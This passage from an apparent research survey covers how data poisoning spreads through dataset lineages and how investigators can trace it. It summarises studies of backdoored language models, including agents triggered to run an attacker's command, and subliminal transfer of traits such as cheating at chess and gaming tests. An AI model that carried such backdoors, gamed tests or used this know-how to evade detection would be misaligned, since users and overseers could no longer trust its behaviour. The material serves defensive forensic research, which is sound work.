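*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a language model with unusually well-documented training data, gives realistic numbers. The model's developers drew 84.5 million documents from a pool of 9.67 billion web documents to make a small experimental mixture. If every document had the same chance of being drawn, the probability p that a single poisoned page would enter the mixture is about 0.87 per cent. The probability that at least one copy would enter is 58 per cent with 100 copies and 89 per cent with 250.

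However, the developers removed duplicates before they sampled. A hundred identical copies would have become one, and the probability would have fallen from 58 per cent back to 0.87 per cent. An investigator therefore needs to know both the steps and their order.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every document and doesn't depend on k. However, the Olmo developers sampled some topics and quality levels more heavily than others. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual web dataset that keeps one document from each group of near-copies and records how many there were. Its builders used those counts to decide which documents to repeat, so extra copies can still make an item more prominent in that dataset after deduplication.

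Samples of the same parent may not be independent of one another either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes sampling software that always picks the same documents when given the same settings. For a series of test models of increasing size, each sample is contained in the next larger one. This makes experiments easier to compare, but it could badly mislead an investigator. Suppose ten datasets each contain half of A, and all ten test clean. If their builders sampled independently, a poisoned item in A would be absent from all ten only about once in 1,000 times, so A looks almost certain to be clean. If all ten contain the same half, there is a one in two chance that the item is absent from all of them.

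### Which copy survives deduplication?

Exact deduplication compares fingerprints, or hashes, of whole documents, so it misses a copy that differs by one character. Most pipelines therefore add MinHash to look for near-copies.

MinHash starts by cutting each document into short overlapping pieces. The similarity S of two documents is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in the two together. MinHash estimates this from a short list of numbers computed for each document. Comparing every pair of lists would take too long, so the software splits each list into bands and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole band. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) gives the probability of this for r bands of b numbers each:

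P = 1 − (1 − Sᵇ)ʳ

The settings make a noticeable difference:

| Similarity of the two documents | *Nemotron-CC-Math*: 20 bands of 13 | *FineWeb2*: 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The pipelines may split documents differently, so the two columns don't describe exactly the same pairs. Still, a lightly edited copy of a poisoned page could easily survive as a separate document in one dataset and disappear from another.

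Deduplication normally keeps one copy of an item but removes the evidence of where the other copies were. The rule for choosing which copy to keep therefore decides which source label remains. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) merged several web datasets and kept whichever copy their software processed first. The Olmo developers kept the copy with the latest crawl date. Reflection ranked copies by source and quality, and for identical code files it preferred the repository with more stars and forks, which are rough measures of popularity. A few builders keep more than one copy. For example, *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that retains several near-copies from each group.

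Suppose someone puts a poisoned file in an obscure code repository, and the maintainers of a popular one copy it. Reflection's rule keeps the popular repository's copy and labels it with that repository's name. The label correctly records where that copy was held, but anyone who takes it as the origin will blame the wrong repository. Olmo's rule gives a page that appeared in many crawls the date of the last one. An investigator who mistook this for the date the page first appeared would wrongly rule out all the earlier crawls.

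Dataset builders can avoid the problem by keeping the labels of the copies they discard. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a dataset of German academic web pages in which a document's alternative web addresses are kept alongside the main one. Alrashed and Orabona record how many source datasets contained each document. A count is less useful than a list of the sources, but an investigator can still tell from it that the surviving label is only one of several.

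Near-copies cause a more basic problem when only one of them is poisoned. Suppose A holds a clean web page and B holds the same page with one poisoned sentence added. When the builders of D merge A and B, the deduplication software treats the two pages as duplicates and keeps one. If it keeps A's version, D is clean even though one of its parents is affected. Whether the poisoned page passes from B to D therefore depends on what A contains. The spread models in the earlier sections don't allow for this, because in all of them an extra parent can only make a child more likely to be affected.

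Deduplicating questions regardless of their answers has the same effect. Li and colleagues did this when they built a training set from 31 datasets that had no recorded parents. They first removed rows that repeated a question, then removed near-copies with MinHash. These steps, along with filters for length and language, cut about 8.7 million rows to 570,000. A poisoned answer to a common question would have survived the first step only if its row happened to be the one they kept.

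### How often do rows arrive twice?

Lost labels matter most when the same row often reaches a dataset by more than one route. Li and colleagues measured this by looking for rows with identical instructions, inputs and outputs. In 17 of their 83 starting datasets, more than 1 per cent of rows were redundant. The highest rates were 46.48 per cent in open-instruct-v1, 27.96 per cent in opc-sft-stage2 and 23.12 per cent in codeforces-cots.

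In the graph, Open-instruct-v1 has one arrow from self_instruct and another from alpaca, which itself draws on self_instruct. Fast-Math-R1-SFT includes OpenR1-Math-220k directly and again through Light-R1-SFTData, and 5.30 per cent of its rows were redundant. In both cases an item can arrive by two routes, as in the seven-dataset example, where an item from A can reach E through C or through D.

The other 66 datasets had rates of 1 per cent or less, so exact repeats are a problem in only some datasets. But the test cannot detect rows that someone has reformatted or reworded. It also misses repeats that the builders had already removed, which are the ones whose labels are gone.

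### Filtering

A filter can remove the item completely. Recent pipelines discard most of what they start with. Each percentage here is a share of what the previous step left, except that *FLUX* (2026) reports a single round of deduplication across two Common Crawl releases from late 2025:

| Source | Step | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Rule-based filters | 84.6% of documents |
| | Exact deduplication | 67% of documents |
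| | MinHash deduplication | 23% of documents |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Exact deduplication | 60% of pages |
| | Near-copy removal | 52.6% of tokens |
| | Rule-based filters | 63.0% of tokens |
| | Quality classifiers | 50.0% of tokens |
| *FLUX* | Deduplication | about 34% of tokens |

These averages can't serve as retention probabilities, because a page's chance of surviving the filters depends on its content. In Reflection's pipeline, about 35 per cent of the tokens in mathematical web pages survived the last three steps, compared with 19 per cent for code pages and 7 per cent for general English pages. A poisoner can also write text that looks high-quality, which would give it a much better chance of surviving than the average page.

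In the earlier examples, a filter at C can move the estimated entry point downstream from A to D, because the clean reading at C counts as evidence against A.

But most filters apply fixed rules, so an investigator who has the right version of the builders' software and the poisoned page as it was at the time can rerun the filter. If the filter removes the page, the clean reading at C provides no evidence against A. If it keeps the page, the clean reading is much stronger evidence against A than an average retention probability would suggest. The Olmo developers have published some of their tools, including the one for deduplication. Reflection's web pipeline uses a proprietary parser and classifiers trained in-house, so an outsider probably couldn't repeat its filtering exactly.

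### Rewriting

Builders increasingly use language models to rewrite their sources. Reflection used several open models to turn technical papers and textbooks into exercises, tutorials and discussions for a later stage of Beam's training. The spread models assume that a dataset either holds the item or doesn't, but rewriting can change an item's wording without removing the harm. It can also remove the harm and leave some of the wording. For example, if a model writes new answers to old questions, a poisoned answer will probably disappear, but a search for its question will still find a match.

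Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested rewriting as a defence. They took fine-tuning data containing five kinds of *backdoor*, in which a trigger phrase makes the model comply with harmful requests, and had a language model rewrite every example before training. They then measured how often the trigger worked, averaged over four models:

| Treatment of the training data | Average attack success |
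|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% |
| Rewriting with an instruction to make the text safe | 40.2% |
| The same, with similar harmless examples for reference | 30.7% |

Rewriting helped considerably, but even with the best method the attacks still worked almost a third of the time. These figures measure the behaviour of a model trained on the whole rewritten dataset, so they cannot be used as retention probabilities, which would be the share of poisoned examples that stayed harmful. Rewriting works less well on some kinds of poison. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference survived even when another model paraphrased every sample.

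The main danger for localisation is that a search for the original text misses rewritten copies, which can turn a near tie between possible sources into a confident and possibly wrong answer. Suppose the builders of C rewrote everything they took from A, while the other builders copied their parents' rows with the usual retention probability of 0.9. A text search finds the item in E and F but not in C or G. An investigator who doesn't know about the rewriting would treat the clean result at C as evidence against A, and would put the probability of being the source at about 85 per cent for D and 8 per cent for A. An investigator who knows about it would ignore C's result and get about 50 per cent for D and 45 per cent for A.

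Searching for the new wording causes the opposite mistake. C looks like the entry point because it is the first dataset to contain that wording, but its builders only rephrased something they had inherited. Li and colleagues argue that lineage records are more robust than text matching here, because the arrow from A to C remains correct however much the text changes. The arrow identifies A as a possible source, but it doesn't show whether the harm survived the rewriting. Finding that out requires a test for the behaviour, which usually means training a model.

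### One dataset with several contents

If a dataset is a list of web addresses, whether it contains a given item may depend on when it is downloaded. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced split-view poisoning, in which an attacker takes over a listed address and changes what later users download.

Harmless changes alone show the scale of the problem. Carlini and colleagues compared the original contents of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, with two downloads they made in 2022. About 175 million images had changed by the first download and 183 million by the second. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack on this dataset.

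A single node for LAION-400M would therefore combine many different datasets. A copy that an investigator downloads today may differ from the one a laboratory trained on two years ago. It may lack a poisoned item that the laboratory received, or contain one that the laboratory never received. Each download needs its own node and date, like the separate releases in earlier sections.

Inheritance also becomes harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues note that people often use the largest lists as sources for smaller ones, such as LAION-Aesthetics. Because a child list inherits only the addresses of images, someone can take over an address after the parent's users have downloaded their copies. The poison can then appear in copies of the child while every existing copy of the parent is clean. A rule that traces poison to an affected dataset with no affected parent would then point to the child's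 curators, who only copied a list.

The main defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, so that users can discard any that have changed. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three more datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Checking can also discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing.

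Another approach is to record which data a developer used. *Datasig*, a prototype from the security company Trail of Bits, hashes every item in a dataset and uses MinHash to produce a compact fingerprint. Comparing two fingerprints shows roughly how much two copies have in common, without access to either copy. In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it estimated an overlap of 52.5 per cent when the true figure was 50. With 400 hashes, the error can reach about 5 percentage points. This is accurate enough to show that two laboratories have substantially different copies, but not to reveal a few poisoned images among millions.

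For Beam's pre-training data, Reflection compiled the whole training sequence before the first training step and linked every stretch of text to its source document. An investigator with access to this record could see the exact text the model was trained on, even if the web pages had since changed. But each link leads only to the copy that survived deduplication.

### The same page, scraped twice

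Two datasets can also contain the same item because their builders scraped the same web page, which can look just like one dataset inheriting the item from the other. When Alrashed and Orabona combined seven Arabic web datasets, removing near-copies cut the total by about 41 per cent, from 300.9 billion tokens to 177.8 billion. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which separate teams built from web crawls, shared more than 5 billion tokens.

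Another pair, C4 and CulturaX, shared more than 9 billion. Alrashed and Orabona attribute both overlaps to independent teams choosing to keep the same text. But they also mention that CulturaX's builders merged mC4, the multilingual version of C4, with another dataset, so at least part of the second overlap is probably inherited. The amount of shared text doesn't distinguish inheritance from independent selection, so an investigator who inferred arrows from it could easily add a false one between FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0.

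Some datasets overlap less. *RefinedGAW* reports that only 5 per cent of its web pages and 9 per cent of its PDFs had a possible near-copy in any of three other German datasets. Separate entry is presumably less common among specialised collections than among general scrapes.

Where separate scrapers do collect the same poisoned item, the assumption that entry points are independent and rare fails. Suppose a poisoned page is online, and the scrapers behind datasets A and B each have a separate 50 per cent chance of collecting it. The item is then as likely to enter both datasets as to enter A alone. A model that separately gives each dataset a 1 per cent chance of being an entry point would make entry into both 99 times less likely than entry into A alone.

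The resulting error can place the source too far upstream. If A and B both drew on an older archive, Z, a method that favours a single source would trace the item in both back to Z. That answer is wrong if the page went online after Z was complete. If Z is too large to search, the investigator may not be able to check whether it contains the item.

One solution is to add the web page itself as a node, with an arrow to every scrape that visited its address while the poison was online. One starting point can then explain both entries. This requires addresses and crawl dates, which some datasets don't provide. The RefinedGAW researchers, for example, couldn't compare addresses with one of the three German datasets because it has none. When this information is missing, the text may still contain clues. Different programs often extract slightly different text from the same page, so if two datasets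 share stray menu text or a broken equation, one may have copied it from the other. But two teams using the same public extraction tool could also produce the same errors from separate scrapes.

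## What does a detection in a fine-tuned model say about its data?

Rewriting, deduplication and dead web pages can leave an investigator with no text to search for. If a model trained on the data is still available, its behaviour can provide evidence instead. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model on dataset E, and the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. The model then acts as an observer attached to E, but its misbehaviour alone does not establish that E contains the poisoned data.

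A fine-tuned model has at least two parents, the fine-tuning dataset and the base model with all its pre-training data, and the behaviour could have come from either. An item's effect also depends on the rest of the training mixture, so an item that changes one model may have no effect on another. A model's behaviour therefore doesn't by itself establish whether a dataset it was trained on contains the item. The spread models in the earlier sections describe only which datasets contain the item, not which models show the behaviour.

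### How much poison does it take?

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which suggested that larger models were safer because an attacker would have to plant more text to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

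The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, so shares that differed by a factor of about 20 had much the same effect. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference when the number of poisoned ones stayed the same.

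The share of poisoned documents in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether a model trained on it will have a backdoor. If a dataset has 500 poisoned documents, merging it with a hundred times as much clean text cuts their share about a hundredfold but keeps all 500, so a model trained on the result would probably still have the backdoor. Taking a random tenth of the original dataset leaves the share about the same but keeps only about 50 poisoned documents, so a model trained on that sample probably wouldn't have the backdoor.

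Poisoned documents from several parent datasets can also add up. If three datasets each hold 100 different poisoned documents, a model trained on all three should test positive even though a model trained on any one of them should test clean. The merged dataset would then look like the entry point, although no poisoned documents were added during the merge.

Draganov and colleagues, however, found that the strength of their covert attack depended on the poison's share of the data, not on the number of poisoned examples. An investigator who doesn't know what kind of poison was used can't use either figure to estimate how likely the model is to show the poisoned behaviour.

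### Poison that outlasts clean training

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they left open whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then put the models through the later stages using only clean data: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

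The backdoor makes the finished model, an agent that can operate a computer, run a command of the attacker's choosing. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. The success rates for the largest model, with two kinds of trigger, were:

| Trigger | After example answers | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
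|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean training did little to remove the backdoor once it had appeared. Larger models were also more vulnerable. With the ordinary-text trigger, the final rates for the two smaller models were 13.1 and 51.9 per cent.

Straight after pre-training, a stage earlier than the first column, the backdoor's success rate was low because the base model hadn't yet learned the conversational format of the tests. The backdoor emerged only after fine-tuning on clean examples. An investigator who found nothing in the base model and a backdoor in the fine-tuned one would naturally blame the fine-tuning data, even though the poison was in the pre-training data.

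Changing one parent at a time would be a better test. The investigator could fine-tune the suspect base model on other data, and fine-tune another base model on the suspect data. In a case like this one, the backdoor should appear in the first model but not the second.

Smaller amounts of poisoned data are harder to detect. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, and on none without the trigger. At that rate, an investigator who knew the trigger and tried 50 prompts, 32 times each, would have only about an even chance of seeing the behaviour. The run used ten times the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed, so 250 is not a general threshold. Their figure was for a simpler behaviour, in models that had not gone through later training.

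### When clean data brings out the poison

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor emerged during a later stage of training on clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also bring out poison within a single training set. In their cases, the poison had little effect until it was mixed with clean data.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue number sequences for a user called Michael. It answered with lists of numbers that contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when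 a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the change.

The effect also appeared in other settings:

| Behaviour, tested with the trigger present | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| German answers, from number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| A 19th-century persona, from outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
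| Misaligned answers, from examples of gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| An image classifier misreading marked digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael, so these lists don't establish which of the two goes with the German trait. Training tends to attach the trait to the task, the more prominent feature, so the trait doesn't appear in answers to everyday questions, which contain no number task. The clean lists add many examples of the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better predictor.

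A simple regression model expresses this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger, P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated examples, with q at 0, leave it at 0.03. The experiment showed the same contrast: when general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers.

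Suppose that dataset A holds the 5,000 poisoned lists, B holds the 100,000 clean ones, and D merges them. Models trained on A or B alone test clean, but a model trained on D has the backdoor. The earlier rule for a fully tested graph selects the affected dataset that has no affected parent, which here is D. The integer programme also selects D, because the clean reading at A sets x_A to 0. Both answers are wrong, even though every test of behaviour was accurate. The rule is still sound for finding which datasets hold an item, but it fails for behaviour because a child dataset can supply the contrast that its parent lacked.

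Retraining doesn't show which dataset was poisoned either. Dropping A from the mixture removes the backdoor, but so does dropping B, which never held a poisoned item.

Nobody knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues built the poison themselves, tested only an image classifier and two small models, and did no pre-training. The effect also depends on the amount of poison. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones. With a great deal of poison, clean data may be unnecessary, since Gemma 3 4B learned the German trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Similar conditions could arise in ordinary datasets, because curators often merge collections with the same format, and a template or tag peculiar to one source could act as the trigger.

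### Traits that leave no sign in the text

The German experiment relies on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to choose cats when asked about its favourite animal.

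More worrying traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another test, the teacher tended to cheat at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

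Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from a teacher model to a student. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports on students trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher that preferred a particular animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

An investigator tracing such a trait has no poisoned row to look for, so even a careful text search would find nothing in any dataset between teacher and student. The entry point is the teacher model, which a graph of datasets alone would omit. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking provenance and directly testing the model that wrote the data may still work where inspecting the text fails. Attributing the trait to individual examples is not a reliable substitute, judging by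 the title of *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning? Not Reliably* (2026).

Subliminal traits can also persist through a long chain of models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned three teachers to prefer owls, then trained ten generations of students from each. Every generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first generation in 55.6 per cent of answers, the tenth in 21.1 per cent, and the base model in none.

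Even in this simple chain, a retention probability would have been hard to estimate. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of output that passed the numbers-only filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. Real lineages also branch and merge, and Vo and colleagues do not establish whether mixing would dilute or reinforce a subliminal trait.

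The result also depended on the prompt. Without the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. Their internal activity still shifted in the direction of the teachers' on every prompt, but measuring that shift used the original teachers, which an investigator looking for an unknown source wouldn't have.

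Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call the effect a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Clarke and colleagues saw their German trait pass under full training, though it later faded in most runs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in every task tested, with large differences between traits, and offers a method for preventing it.

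Transfer also usually requires teacher and student to share a base model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, for example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This could narrow the search to teachers from the student's own family, but only tentatively, because Draganov and colleagues' attack, a modified form of subliminal learning, crossed between families. The requirement also complicates the test that changes one parent at a time, because if the investigator fine-tunes an unrelated base model on the suspect data, the trait may not transfer and poisoned data could appear clean. Using a clean copy of the student's base model would be safer.

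### What is a clean test worth?

A test that doesn't include a backdoor's trigger shows little sign of the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after pre-training, against 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned one. Letting a model write freely doesn't help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 samples that the model wrote freely had anything to do with it.

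Active questioning does better. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each one. The agent's ten guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool.

Bayes' rule shows how little a clean reading from such a test can mean. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being poisoned, and the test detects poison 30 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. A poisoned model then tests clean with probability 0.7, and an unpoisoned model always does. After a clean reading, the probability of poison is

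(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.85

or about 41 per cent. The test has moved the investigator only nine points from where they started.

A test is much more informative when it is designed for the right kind of poison. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied poison activated by a type of task, such as writing verse, instead of a trigger phrase. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with its base across a list of 141 tasks. It flagged 57 of 108 poisoned models and one of 30 clean ones. When they removed the poisoned task from the list, it flagged only eight of the 108.

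The table applies the same calculation to these results, starting from 50 per cent and ignoring false alarms. It also treats the agent's correct guesses as detections:

| Test | Poisoned models detected | Chance of poison after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, poisoned task not on the list | 7% | 48% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 36% | 39% |
| Sun and colleagues, poisoned task on the list | 53% | 32% |
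| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58% | 30% |
| Microsoft scanner, fixed-output backdoors | 88% | 11% |

Repeating a weak test helps only if the repeats are independent. Nine independent clean readings from the 30 per cent test would bring the probability of poison down to about 4 per cent. But if the test's list of tasks or phrases omits the one that matters, further runs will mostly repeat the same miss.

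In the seven-dataset example, with reliable tests and a retention probability of 0.9, the clean reading at G left B with a 4 per cent chance of being the entry point. Suppose the reading instead came from a model trained on G, and the test had a 30 per cent chance of detecting the item if G held it. An item that entered at B would then still give a clean reading with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.73. B's probability rises to about 25 per cent, with D at 38 and A at 37. Treating the model's clean result as a thorough search of G would wrongly leave B at 4 per cent.

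A detection can be a false alarm. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that looks for backdoors in a model's weights. The test caught every backdoor tried, but it also flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a different learning rate from the models used to set the threshold. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

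Even a correct detection may give an investigator nothing to search for in the parent datasets. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a method that recovers triggers from backdoored models. The recovered triggers set off harmful answers almost as reliably as the planted ones, but most were garbled strings with little or no connection to the originals. A search for such a string would probably find nothing, even in the dataset where the poison entered.

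## Can poisoned items be traced without a spread model?

An investigator needs a spread model only to make up for datasets that nobody has tested. If they know the text of the poisoned item and can open every dataset upstream of the affected ones, they can search for it directly. In the seven-dataset example, they would search A, B, C and D. If there was only one entry point, finding the item in A would show that it entered there, because A has no parents. The original three readings left A and D tied, so graph methods are worth using only where a direct search is impossible or impractical.

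Huang and colleagues traced rows in reinforcement-learning datasets in much this way, and used release order to decide which of the datasets containing a row came first. If the investigator knows which datasets were derived from which, they can instead look for the affected dataset with no affected parent, without relying on dates.

Scanning a whole dataset for an item is often feasible. A machine that reads one gigabyte per second needs about 12 days to scan a million gigabytes, and a hundred such machines need less than three hours. Most fine-tuning datasets are far smaller. But rescanning the data for each new item is wasteful, so developers who expect many searches build an index.

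### Searching an indexed corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that matches a language model's output against trillions of tokens of its training data. The tool uses a *suffix array*, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are next to one another, so the tool can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. A trillion positions take about 40 halvings, and doubling the corpus adds one more.

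The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the software matches a model's answer to the corpus. The software splits the answer into tokens and, from each token that begins a word, finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the corpus. It then adjusts the ends of these passages so that they don't cut through words, and discards any passage that lies inside a longer one. In the survey's example, a model's short biography of the singer Celine Dion contains several matching passages, including one about her birthplace.

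Searching the corpus for text that matches a bad output is useful when an investigator doesn't yet know which item caused it. For example, if a backdoor makes an agent run a particular command, searching for that command may find the poisoned documents. A backdoor that produces gibberish may give no long match at all. A match shows only that the corpus contains the same words, and a common phrase may appear in thousands of harmless documents.

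Small edits can defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that many files share. The test used mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 per cent if the true source always comes first and 50 per cent if it always comes second. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a method called HST. It did better than HST on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable or function.

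### Fingerprints instead of data

A company that won't share a dataset could publish a hash of every row. Anyone with the poisoned item could then compute its hash and look for it in the list, even after the company had deleted the dataset. At 32 bytes per hash, a list for the 9.67 billion web documents in the Olmo developers' pool would take about 310 gigabytes.

Such a list can identify only exact copies. MinHash fingerprints for each row would also find near-copies, but the settings in *FineWeb2* require 112 numbers per document. Either kind of list would let outsiders check whether a particular book or web page was in the data, which a company worried about copyright claims may not want.

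Fingerprints of whole datasets, such as those from Trail of Bits' Datasig, are much smaller but can't identify individual items. They could still help find an undeclared parent dataset that contributed many rows.

### Removing groups of examples

An investigator who has a bad output but not the poisoned item's text needs *training-data attribution*, which estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. This would take a separate training run for every example, and it would often find nothing, because removing one of the 250 poisoned documents behind a backdoor, for example, leaves the other 249 in place.

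*Influence functions* estimate how removing a training example would affect a model, without retraining it. They use *gradients*, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. Shan and colleagues tested this method on a backdoored image classifier, and fewer than 69 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. On a larger dataset of about 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

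Their own method, Poison Forensics, looks for groups of responsible examples instead. The investigator needs the misclassified input, the model and all its training data. For each training example, the software calculates how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model had to "unlearn" the example, which means giving every label the same probability. It then sorts the examples into two clusters, grouping those with similar effects.

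Next, the software tests each cluster by fine-tuning the model to unlearn that cluster while still performing well on the rest of the data. If the model's confidence in the attacker's label does not fall, the cluster is clean and the software discards it. It splits the remaining data into two new clusters and repeats the process until it can't discard any more data. In the backdoor tests, this took three or four rounds on average.

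The test can clearly distinguish poisoned clusters from innocent ones. In one experiment, the model's average loss (a measure of error) before unlearning corresponded to a probability of about 91 per cent for the attacker's label. That probability rose to 98 per cent after the model unlearned an innocent cluster and fell to 0.1 per cent after it unlearned a poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering image recognition and malware detection. Between 98.4 and 99.8 per cent of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found 96.8 to 99.9 per cent of all poisoned examples. A trace took from two minutes to three and a half hours. The poisoned examples it missed seem to have contributed little to the attacks. In the backdoor test with the lowest detection rate, removing the missed examples reduced the attack's success by 0.08 per cent,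 compared with 1.02 per cent for removing the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

Later researchers found cases where the method did much worse. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested it on 20,431 images with very uneven class sizes, where the attacker's label belonged to a large class. It found every poisoned image but also flagged 18.9 per cent of the clean ones. About a tenth of the images were poisoned, so it flagged roughly 3,500 clean images along with 2,000 poisoned ones.

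Clean examples of a large class also push the model towards that class, so they can appear responsible for the attack. To separate them from poisoned examples, Jia and colleagues also measured each example's influence on a second, harmless input with the same label. Clean examples of the class tend to influence both inputs, while poisoned ones mainly influence the attack input. With this comparison, their method wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of clean images and missed 0.5 per cent of poisoned ones.

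Poison Forensics also performed poorly on language models that complete code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that the method missed between 17 and 89 per cent of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. They explain that attackers design poisoned code to look ordinary, so it doesn't form a separate cluster.

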